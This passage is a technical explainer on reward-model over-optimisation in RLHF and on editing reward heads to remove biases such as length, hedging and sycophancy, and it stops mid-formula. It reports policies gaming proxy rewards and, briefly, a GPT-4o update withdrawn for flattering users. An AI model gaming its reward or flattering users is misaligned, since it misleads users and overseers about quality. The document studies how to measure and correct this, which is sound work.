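# Over-optimisation and distribution shift when a policy is trained against a modified reward model

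## Reward models, policy optimisation and over-optimisation

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's response to a prompt by estimating how much people would like it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a text predictor into a chat assistant, developers adjust the language model until its responses score highly. The score only approximates what people want, so a response can score highly without being what they want. If a reward model gives longer responses higher scores because of their length, a language model trained against it tends to write long answers, even when the extra length doesn't help anyone. Developers who notice such a fault can retrain the reward model or modify the existing one so that length no longer affects the score.

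The language model being optimised is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and the same model before optimisation is called the reference policy. Over-optimisation means that the reward model's score keeps rising while quality, judged by a more trusted measure, stalls or falls.

### From preference pairs to a score

The raw material is comparisons. A person, or sometimes another AI model, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released about 65,000 such judgements on summaries of Reddit posts. Something then has to connect choices to scores, and the usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which a response's chance of winning depends only on its lead in reward:

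P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the score. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

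A pair in the right order by a margin of 2 costs 0.13. The same margin the wrong way round costs 2.13.

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, as a result, adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the penalised objective described below. A reward of 3 therefore has meaning only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, and the training gives no basis for comparing it across prompts.

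Most reward models are language models with the last layer replaced. By the final token of the response the network has computed a hidden state h, a long list of numbers that encodes what it has extracted from the text. An ordinary language model turns h into a prediction of the next token. A reward model has a reward head instead, a single linear layer:

r = w·h + b

The vector w holds one learned weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of the products, and b is a constant that cancels in every comparison. Two responses therefore differ in reward by exactly w·(h₁ − h₂). Because this step is linear, if one direction in the space of hidden states tracks length, the reward due to that direction is a separate term in the sum. A developer can calculate that term and subtract it, which is one way to remove an attribute from a finished reward model.

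### Two ways of optimising against the score

The simpler method, best-of-n sampling, involves no training. The reference policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every reward would not change which response is returned.

The usual gauge of how far this moves the output away from the reference policy is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses y from the new policy π. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n the standard formula is

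KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

If each possible response is labelled with its reward percentile u, an ordinary draw from the reference policy has u spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence from the reference policy is then the integral of n·u^(n−1)·log(n·u^(n−1)) from 0 to 1, which equals log n − (n−1)/n. This is about 1.8 nats for n = 16, 3.2 for n = 64 and 4.5 for n = 256. Each further quadrupling of n adds only about 1.4 nats, so getting far from the reference policy by sampling takes a very large number of draws.

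*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when the n draws are unlikely to contain duplicates, which is usually the case for long free-form answers but may well not be for one-word answers.

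Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead of filtering its output. The usual objective has a penalty of strength β on drift:

maximise E_π[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form, and the derivation is short. Since the KL term is itself an average over π, the objective equals

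−β·E_π[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)))].

The denominator inside the logarithm would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses, and let π* be the denominator divided by Z(x). The objective becomes

−β·KL(π ‖ π*) + β·log Z(x).

The second term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The maximum is therefore at π = π*, that is,

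π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). If one response scores 1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of about 7.4 when β = 0.5, and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the scale of the rewards matters here, unlike in best-of-n.

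Computing Z(x) is infeasible in practice because it sums over every possible text, so training approaches the optimum in small steps. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the current policy and compares their rewards with the predictions of a second network, the value model. It then raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than predicted and lowers the probability of the others, clipping each update to prevent abrupt changes in the policy. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token.

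Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does not use the value model. It samples a group of responses to one prompt (64 in that work), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The normalised reward determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of each response, and GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss separately. Multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same positive number does not change the normalised values, but the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards still matter. Dividing by the standard deviation also scales small spreads in reward to the same size as large ones. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this division favours prompts whose responses vary little in correctness.

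### Measuring over-optimisation

People who trained policies against reward models knew about over-optimisation well before anyone measured it carefully. Measuring it was expensive because tracing a curve takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of these for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters (6 billion in some runs) against a proxy alone and scored the results with both models, treating the gold reward as the more trusted score.

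The proxy reward went on climbing, while the gold reward climbed, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold reward, one for each method. The constants α and β in them come from the fit and vary with the reward model; this β has nothing to do with the penalty strength. Setting the derivative of each curve to zero (α − 2βd = 0 for best-of-n, α − β − β log d = 0 for reinforcement learning) gives the peaks:

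| Method | Gold reward | Peak at d = | Gold reward at the peak | Gain all gone at d = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | exp(α/β − 1) | β·exp(α/β − 1) | exp(α/β) |

A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum best-of-n score, but this is the location of the maximum, not its height. The last column follows from the convention that the reference policy has an average gold reward of zero. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

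Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Their reinforcement-learning curve is less reliable near the start, where its infinite slope cannot be right, but they kept it because the alternatives fitted worse.

Several of their other findings bear on when to stop optimising. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The larger policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so a KL that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

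"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL, but with no measurable improvement in gold reward. The penalty affected gold reward much as early stopping would. The paper cautions that this result may be sensitive to training settings, but it still counts against relying on the penalty to prevent over-optimisation.

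One example from the paper shows how individual responses can vary behind the smooth averages. The prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the top-scoring response was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a muddled answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy reward from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a passage about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model, like the proxy, therefore scored the pothole passage above "A sponge". "Gold" here means only "more trusted", and Gao and colleagues say their design cannot capture the gap between the gold labels and what people want.

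They also found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied this question using newer and larger models, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they swept n up to 8,192 on 128 fresh prompts and recorded the highest gold reward. That peak grew slowly, roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in M, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by about 40%.

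Their theory gives a reason. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution lies only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. Separately, a KL budget of K nats limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. The gain cannot exceed the smaller of these two bounds, so beyond a KL of roughly log M (less a correction for comparisons irrelevant to the prompt), further optimisation cannot increase the gain and may do harm.

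The square-root law is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted stored responses, and they leave training a policy to future work.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, and evaluates them with GPT-4's verdicts instead of a gold reward. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

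### Wrong from the start, or wrong later

A gold reward that falls while the proxy rises could have more than one cause, and the cause decides what would help. Suppose first that the proxy reward is simply the gold reward plus random noise. Selecting high scores then selects partly for lucky noise. If both parts follow normal distributions with mean zero, a response with proxy reward s has an expected gold reward of

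s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, a proxy gain of 2 brings a gold gain of 1. The proxy overstates the gain at every stage, but the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does, so this kind of noise cannot explain a fall in the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to distribution shift, in which the reward model becomes inaccurate because the responses it scores no longer resemble those it was fitted on. Suppose, for example, that the longer answer was always the better one in the training data. The proxy learns to reward length, which is correct on those data. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, at lengths where more words no longer help, but the proxy still rewards the extra length. Gao and colleagues expect distribution shift to account for most of the β term in their curves, and noise to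 account for the shortfall in the α term. That is a reasonable reading of the fits, but no experiment in the paper separates the two effects.

Some faults in a reward model are present from the beginning but go unnoticed until optimisation starts. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model that scores longer answers higher will rank ordinary responses quite well. A policy trained against it can then get high scores by writing long answers that contain little information.

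Fresh data helps with distribution shift but not with noise. Suppose developers split the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on new responses before each round. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement-learning formula gives an extra gold reward of βd·log k, while the α term is unchanged. This is a calculation from the fitted curve, and Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment.

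In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. He argues that an overfitted model does badly on held-out examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised policy has improved at earning proxy reward, even on held-out prompts. He calls this a problem of measurement, not generalisation. That seems right about the policy but less so about the reward model, which in the length example fails because it does not generalise to responses unlike those in its training data.

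Ordinary tests can miss over-optimisation. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, even endorsing one who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Lambert, citing OpenAI's post-mortem, recounts that a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had overpowered the other rewards during training. Offline benchmark results were good and trial users preferred the new version. Some expert testers said it felt off, but no pre-release evaluation tracked sycophancy.

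An obvious remedy is to find the attribute that the reward model wrongly favours and remove it from the reward. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this for length and other attributes in five reward models. The targeted biases shrank, and accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, did not drop significantly. But the benchmark's responses existed before anyone optimised against the modified reward, whereas a policy in training writes new responses, selected for whatever that reward still favours. This leaves open whether developers can safely train a policy against a modified reward model that has passed its tests.

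## Ways to remove an attribute from a trained reward model

Developers can remove an attribute from a trained reward model by correcting its output score, the hidden state passed to the reward head, or the head's weights. Correcting the score requires only a way to measure the attribute. The other two methods require access to the model's internals and some examples for finding the direction in the hidden state associated with the attribute. All three leave the rest of the network unchanged, so they take far less compute than retraining.

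### Correcting the score

The simplest correction treats the reward model as a closed box. A developer collects responses with their rewards and lengths, estimates the average reward at each length, and subtracts that average from every score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − E[r | length of y]

Subtracting the average reward for answers of the same length leaves the part of the reward that length does not predict. If 400-word answers average 2.5, a 400-word answer with a reward of 3 ends up at 0.5. The same method works for anything a program can count, such as bullet points. It is harder to apply to flattery, because measuring flattery requires a second model. The subtraction also makes no distinction between reward for padding and reward for content that takes up space, so if good explanations tend to be long, it removes some of the reward for explaining well.

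In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), Huang and colleagues published a length calibration of this family. Fein and colleagues tested it with five reward models on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, using 64 candidate responses to each of 512 prompts. When they pooled the responses to all prompts, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the average rose from 0.10 to 0.116. It also rose on grade-school maths questions from the GSM8K dataset, from 0.076 to 0.096.

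A straight-line version of the correction shows how this can happen. Let b_w be the slope of reward against length among responses to one prompt, and b_b the slope across prompts, using each prompt's average reward and average length. Let V_w and V_b be the corresponding variances in length. A line through the pooled data has the slope

(V_w·b_w + V_b·b_b) / (V_w + V_b),

and subtracting it leaves a within-prompt slope of

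V_b·(b_w − b_b) / (V_w + V_b).

Subtracting a single line fitted to reward against length over all prompts removes the length preference within prompts only if the slopes within and across prompts are equal or all prompts have the same average response length. If length varies as much within prompts as across them, and the slopes are 0.2 within prompts and 0.8 across them (per 100 words), the pooled line has a slope of 0.5. Subtracting it turns a mild preference for length within prompts into a penalty of 0.3 per 100 words.

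The slopes need not agree, because preference training leaves each prompt's average reward, and therefore b_b, partly arbitrary. The signs of the correlations fit this account. On AlpacaEval, the calibration turned three positive within-prompt correlations negative, one of them from +0.088 to −0.228. On GSM8K, all five were positive after calibration, including two that had started slightly below zero. A developer could avoid the problem by fitting the correction to deviations from each prompt's averages, which requires several responses per prompt.

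### Projecting a direction out of the hidden state

Fein and colleagues' own method, null-space projection, acts further inside the reward model. It takes two sets of responses that differ in the attribute and in as little else as possible. For length, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each GSM8K problem 100 times, picked a correct solution, and had the same model rewrite it to be longer. The originals averaged 171 words and the rewrites 477. For hedging, the two sets contained the same answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

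The developer records the reward model's final hidden state h for every response. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a vector of length 1, is the probe:

p = (mean h⁺ − mean h⁻) / ‖mean h⁺ − mean h⁻‖

Here h⁺ comes from responses that have the attribute and h⁻ from those that lack it. The projection then replaces each hidden state by

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

The number p·h measures how far h extends along p, and α is the strength of the correction. At α = 1, the correction removes all of h's component along p. To remove several attributes at once, Fein and colleagues first make the probes perpendicular to one another to avoid subtracting any shared part twice.

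Because the head is linear, the same operation is an edit to its weights:

w·h′ + b = w·h − α(p·h)(w·p) + b = [w − α(w·p)p]·h + b

A developer can therefore replace w once by w′ = w − α(w·p)p instead of editing the hidden states. Every response gets the same score as it would if the hidden states were edited, and the model runs as fast as the original. The methods below that edit the head are variants of this projection that choose the direction and the strength differently.

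At α = 1 the new head satisfies w′·p = 0, which guarantees only that the two sets of responses used to build the probe have the same average reward. A particular verbose answer may still outscore its concise version, and the averages may differ on other responses. For the AlpacaEval test, Fein and colleagues built a new probe instead of reusing the one from the maths problems. They took 293 other AlpacaEval prompts and contrasted the two longest of 64 responses to each prompt with the two shortest. Since the long and short responses answer the same prompts, anything that depends only on the prompt cancels. With probes built this way, the average within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.035.

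The effect of a projection depends on the sign of w·p, which varies between reward models. An older model based on DeBERTa rewards verbosity on the maths problems, while the four newer ones penalise it, probably because their developers curated the training data to counter length bias. Removing the length direction therefore lowers DeBERTa's rewards for long answers and tends to raise the others'. On RewardBench 2, the pooled rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). Fein and colleagues regard the rise as the expected repair of an overcorrected model. A developer who wanted less correlation with length would not consider it a repair, although a pooled correlation also reflects the prompts and is hard to interpret on its own.

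### How strongly to project

Fein and colleagues used α = 1 for everything except stated confidence. In that experiment they appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to an answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model would prefer high confidence when it can identify the correct answer and low confidence when it cannot. The measure is the rank correlation between the preferred confidence level and correctness, over four question sets:

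| Reward model | Unmodified | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full projection (α = 1) doubles the correlation, but α = 1.5 destroys it. An edit of strength α multiplies the head's weight along a removed direction by (1 − α). At α = 1.5 the multiplier is −0.5, so the direction affects the score in the opposite way. If the original model favoured "high" regardless of the answer, the edited model probably favours "low" regardless of the answer, so its preference can't track correctness.

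The two Llama-based models do worse at α = 1 than with no correction. They were the best calibrated to begin with, and Fein and colleagues suggest that these models' confidence directions carry real information about correctness. If the hidden state moves further along p when "high" follows a right answer than when it follows a wrong one, projecting out p removes both that difference and the general preference for confidence.

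The paper claims that, for every model, some strength α gives a significant improvement. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the score rises only from 0.350 to 0.353, with uncertainties of nearly 0.01 on both, so there is no detectable gain. The best strength also varies between models, and picking it after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is. A developer would need to choose α using a separate set of questions.

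### How many directions a bias occupies

One projection removes one direction, and an attribute may occupy several. To check, Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of responses apart from their hidden states, removed the direction that the classifier used, and trained a second one on what was left. They scored both by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random response with the attribute above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the five reward models the results were:

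| What the classifier separates | AUC before removal | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose and concise answers | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and direct answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Positions of the chosen answer in a list | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Writing styles of different language models | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with a wrong user and with a right one | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

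Hedging and position each look like a single direction. Length does too in AllenAI-Llama-8B, where removing one direction lowered the AUC from 0.996 to 0.509, but not in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, where the AUC stayed at 0.770. The test removed only one direction, so it doesn't show how many would have to be removed to eliminate length from Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

Fein and colleagues use the table to support dividing biases into simple ones (length, hedging, position), which a projection can fix, and complex ones (sycophancy, model style), which it can't. The evidence for sycophancy is fairly good. A linear classifier could hardly distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one, so a linear edit that discourages harmful agreement will tend to discourage helpful agreement too. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on maths questions, the projection cut helpful agreement from 96% to 28%, while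 harmful agreement rose from 76% to 89%. The evidence for model style is less convincing. Style was harder to detect at the start, but one removal brought it close to chance in four of the five models, and in three of them it ended closer to chance than length did.

The number of hidden-state directions that carry an attribute may also matter less than it seems, because the reward head uses only one direction, w. Even if twenty directions carry some trace of length, the covariance between reward and length is w·C, where C is the single vector of covariances between length and each number in h. Making w perpendicular to C therefore brings the linear correlation to zero. A developer needs several directions to remove several faults, or to remove one fault that takes different forms in different kinds of response.

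### Removing a subspace from the head

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, addressed faults that take many forms. They first built RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 response pairs in which one response is good and the other contains a flaw that a reward model might miss. Of these, 784 pairs concern law, policy or compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers for these pairs, GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to insert one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The flaws fall into eight categories, including invented authority, missing reasoning steps and missing caveats. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark and served only for testing.

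For each reward model, HARVE targets the three or four legal categories with the worst training scores. It keeps only the "fooled" pairs, those in which the model scored the flawed response higher, and averages the shift in hidden state from the good response to the flawed one. This gives one direction per category. The directions overlap, so a singular value decomposition turns them into a set U of perpendicular directions that span the same subspace. The edit is then

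w′ = w − α·UUᵀw,

where UUᵀw is the part of w that lies in the subspace. With one direction this reduces to the formula of Fein and colleagues.

The method needs very little data. About 20 pairs per category, a fifth of the 784 legal pairs, were used to estimate directions, and the model was fooled by perhaps half of those in a typical target category. An average over ten pairs in a space of thousands of dimensions must contain much that is specific to those pairs.

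Using only fooled pairs guarantees a positive cosine between the estimated direction and w. A pair counts as fooled when w·(h_flawed − h_good) is greater than zero, so the average of the fooled pairs' shifts also has a positive dot product with w. Liu and colleagues defend the filter by reporting that the average cosine rises from −0.05 with all pairs to 0.24 with fooled pairs only. The filter ensures that the edit acts on something the head rewards, but the higher cosine is not further evidence that the edit targets a general tendency rather than an accident of the ten pairs.

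On average in the paper's table, the eight reward models preferred the good response in 62% of held-out pairs from the target categories before editing and 86% after. This 24-point gain is larger than the 21.1 points reported in the text. Fine-tuning on a mixture of ordinary preference pairs and benchmark pairs reached about 70%. Editing raised the average in the remaining categories by one point. According to the text, all eight models improved there, but the table shows small losses for three.

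On the hard part of RM-Bench, another benchmark, the average gain was about 5 points. One model, RM-Mistral, accounted for almost half of the total gain across models, rising from 44% to 65%. Some models improved overall but got worse on part of the benchmark. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's maths score, for example, fell from 36% to 29%. RM-Bench is also not an independent test of HARVE, because Liu and colleagues looked at it when they chose α.

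The eight chosen values of α range from 1.10 to 2.50. Because all are above 1, HARVE as tested reverses a preference instead of just removing it. For RM-Mistral, at α = 2.5, the part of the head inside the subspace is reversed and one and a half times as large as before. The edited model penalises whatever the fooled pairs had in common, whether or not it is a flaw in other responses.

Liu and colleagues also tested what the directions contain. They built a general style direction by contrasting the longest and shortest quarters of good responses, then split each flaw direction into a part along the style direction and a remainder. Removing only the style direction lowered the target score by 0.8 points on average, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the full flaw directions raised it by 16.7. They conclude that reward hacking arises from directions that interact.

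A linear head allows a simpler explanation, because the changes in score add up. For example, a pair's hidden states may differ along a flaw direction v, which consists of a style part and a remainder. If removing either part alone reduces the flawed response's lead by 0.6, removing v reduces it by 1.2. If the flawed response led by 1, neither partial edit reverses the pair's ranking, but the full edit does. The percentage of correct pairs can therefore jump without any interaction between directions.

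### Choosing edits from unlabelled responses

HARVE and the projection both require the developer to say in advance which fault to remove. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as *HARVE*, prepares edits for seven attributes and chooses among them for each new set of responses. The attributes are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

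BiasReducer first trains a sparse autoencoder to detect the attributes. This network rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a limited number of features, then rebuilds the original from them. It is trained on the differences in hidden state between the preferred and rejected responses in 53,678 ordinary preference pairs. For a model with 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, the autoencoder has 256 features, of which 128 may be active at once, so it is small and not very sparse.

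An ordinary autoencoder learns features that someone must interpret afterwards. BiasReducer instead reserves one feature for each attribute and trains it to follow a measurement of that attribute, such as the difference in word count. For most attributes, it also trains on rewrites that deliberately increase or decrease the attribute, so that the feature learns which direction means more of it. Another reserved feature captures changes that all rewriting causes. On held-out data, the average correlation between features and measurements was 0.55, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary autoencoder with each attribute matched to its best feature.

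The second step builds the edits. With z_a(h) for the activation of the feature for attribute a, BiasReducer computes the covariance direction over individual training responses and moves the head along it:

C_a = Cov(h, z_a(h))

w_a(λ) = w − λ·[(w·C_a)/(C_a·C_a)]·C_a

λ sets the strength of the edit, as α does. At λ = 1, the new head w′ is perpendicular to C_a. Since Cov(w′·h, z_a) = w′·C_a, the edited reward then has no linear correlation with the feature on those responses.

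Instead of setting λ to 1, BiasReducer tries twelve values from 0.125 to 2 and picks the one that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points. Because the change in every reward is proportional to λ, this is the largest value that passes. The rule does not aim for zero correlation. If removing an attribute barely lowers accuracy, λ can exceed 1 and turn the attribute into a penalty, while an attribute closely tied to quality gets a weak edit. For one model, the method set λ to 1.5 for the length edit and 0.25 for the confidence edit.

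The budget can greatly reduce the gain from the edit. On RM-Bench-Hard, where the better response always has the plainer style, a fixed λ of 1 raised the accuracy of the reward model GRM-8B by 22.8 points, while the strength chosen under the budget raised it by only 9.2. The larger edit probably exceeded the budget on ordinary pairs. The better strength depends on whether the responses to be scored look more like the benchmark or the ordinary pairs.

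The last step needs responses and their original rewards, but no preference labels. For each attribute, BiasReducer computes the size of the covariance between the original reward and the feature, and the average change in reward that the prepared edit would cause. It ranks the attributes by each measure, adds the two ranks, and gives priority to the attribute with the lowest sum. One version applies only the first edit, while the other applies up to four in sequence and checks the accuracy budget after each. For one Qwen-based reward model, sycophancy ranked first on RM-Bench-Hard, and length ranked first on a set of pairs in which people had preferred the shorter and less formatted response.

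Liu and colleagues checked these choices against labels that the method had not seen. The version that combines several edits included the most useful one in 30 of 35 combinations of reward model and bias test, or 86%. Picking four of the seven attributes at random would include it 57% of the time. The choice needs few responses. The method's first pick matched its pick from the full set 89% of the time with 100 pairs and 97% with 200. In every benchmark test, the method chose using the benchmark's own responses. A developer who used it in training would have to decide whether to repeat the choice as the policy's responses changed.

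### Why the covariance direction works better

An autoencoder provides a more obvious direction to edit along. It rebuilds the hidden state by multiplying each feature's activation by a fixed vector, the feature's decoder direction, and adding up the results. If a feature stands for length, its decoder direction V_a seems to be the direction that represents length in the hidden state.

Liu and colleagues compared edits along the covariance direction with edits along the decoder direction, using the same choice of attribute for both. On RM-Bench-Hard, covariance edits improved accuracy by an average of 6.2 points across five reward models, and decoder edits improved it by 0.5. For four of the five models, the decoder edit changed accuracy by about 0.2 points or less. The paper does not test why the results differ, but the algebra suggests a reason.

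If the autoencoder reconstructs h as the sum of all its features' contributions, then, leaving reconstruction error aside,

C_a = Var(z_a)·V_a + Σ Cov(z_k, z_a)·V_k,

where the sum runs over the other features k. The decoder direction is only the first term. The covariance direction also includes every feature that tends to rise and fall with the attribute. A reward model may give nothing for length as such and still favour long answers, because it rewards things that usually come with length. In that case w·V_a is close to zero and an edit along V_a has almost nothing to remove.

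A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose h has two numbers, the first for length itself and the second for the amount of detail. The decoder direction is V = (1, 0), and long answers contain more detail, so C = (1, 2). The head w = (0.1, 1) mostly rewards detail.

| | Head | Covariance of reward with length |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | (0.1, 1) | 2.1 |
| Edit along V | (0, 1) | 2.0 |
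| Edit along C | (−0.32, 0.16) | 0 |

The edit along V removes all direct credit for length and hardly changes the outcome. The edit along C eliminates the covariance by cutting the credit for detail from 1 to 0.16 and penalising length. This is the right correction if the detail was padding, but if it was useful, the edited model has lost most of its ability to reward it. The accuracy budget is the only part of BiasReducer that guards against this loss, and only for responses similar to those in the ordinary preference pairs.

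By the same algebra, the probe of Fein and colleagues is itself a covariance direction. For an attribute that is simply present or absent, with a share q of responses having it,

Cov(h, attribute) = q(1 − q)·(mean h⁺ − mean h⁻),

which points the same way as p. The main difference is in the data. Their pairs hold the content of the answer roughly fixed, so their probe should pick up less of what merely accompanies the attribute in ordinary text. BiasReducer uses ordinary responses and picks up all of it.

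Liu and colleagues also tried an ordinary autoencoder, whose features matched the attributes poorly, and edits along the covariance direction still gained 4.4 points on RM-Bench-Hard. This was far better than editing along the decoder direction of a well-matched feature. When they estimated the covariance from differences between the two responses in a pair instead of from individual responses, the gain fell from 6.2 points to 2.3. The drop is surprising after the failure of pooled length calibration, because differences within a pair cancel whatever depends on the prompt alone. The drop and the calibration failure do not contradict each other, since one test measured accuracy and the other measured within-prompt correlation, but Liu and colleagues do not explain the drop.

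### Suppressing features and single activations

A developer with a sparse autoencoder can also leave the head alone and switch a feature off while the model runs. One way is to set the feature's activation to zero and pass the rebuilt hidden state to the head. This also introduces the autoencoder's reconstruction error into every score, including the scores of responses without the attribute. A cleaner way is to subtract only the feature's own contribution:

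h′ = h − z_a·V_a

The reward then changes by −z_a·(w·V_a). Responses in which the feature is inactive keep their old reward, whereas a projection changes the reward of every response with a component along p. This selectivity depends on how reliably the feature detects the attribute. If it misses half of all flattering responses, for example, those responses keep their reward for flattery.

The size of the correction depends on w·V_a, just as in an edit along the decoder direction. BiasReducer's comparison is therefore relevant to this method too, because a feature can track an attribute well and still contribute little to the reward directly. Suppressing the feature at an earlier layer can have a larger effect, because it also changes any later features that are computed from it and rewarded by the head. This effect is harder to predict because the later layers are nonlinear. No fixed edit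 to the head is equivalent, so a developer has to run the modified model to find out what changed.

Switching off individual numbers in the hidden state, without an autoencoder or a probe, is much cruder, because an attribute's direction usually runs across many numbers and each number contributes to many attributes. Suppose the attribute's direction, p, is spread evenly over 4,096 numbers. Setting 100 of them to zero removes 2.4% of p, measured by squared length, and the same share of any other evenly spread direction, including those that carry correctness. Removing half of p would mean zeroing half of the numbers, which would also remove half of every other evenly spread direction. A projection removes all of p but only a share c² of a direction whose cosine with p is c. For two random directions in that space, c² averages 1 in 4,096.

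Real networks spread attributes less evenly than this, and a few numbers may hold an unusually large part of one attribute. Deleting those numbers would remove more of the attribute for the same damage, but it would still erase whatever else they encode.

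## How a modification changes which response ranks higher

An edit to the reward model affects best-of-n sampling only by changing the order of responses to the same prompt. Policy training also depends on the sizes of the rewards, but it too favours higher-scoring responses. A ranking flip occurs when an edit reverses the order of two responses. For an edit to a linear reward head, the condition for a flip is a short formula.

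### When a pair flips

Take two responses to one prompt, and let m be the margin by which the first outscores the second. With Δh for the difference between their hidden states, m = w·Δh. Projecting out a direction p at strength α changes the margin to

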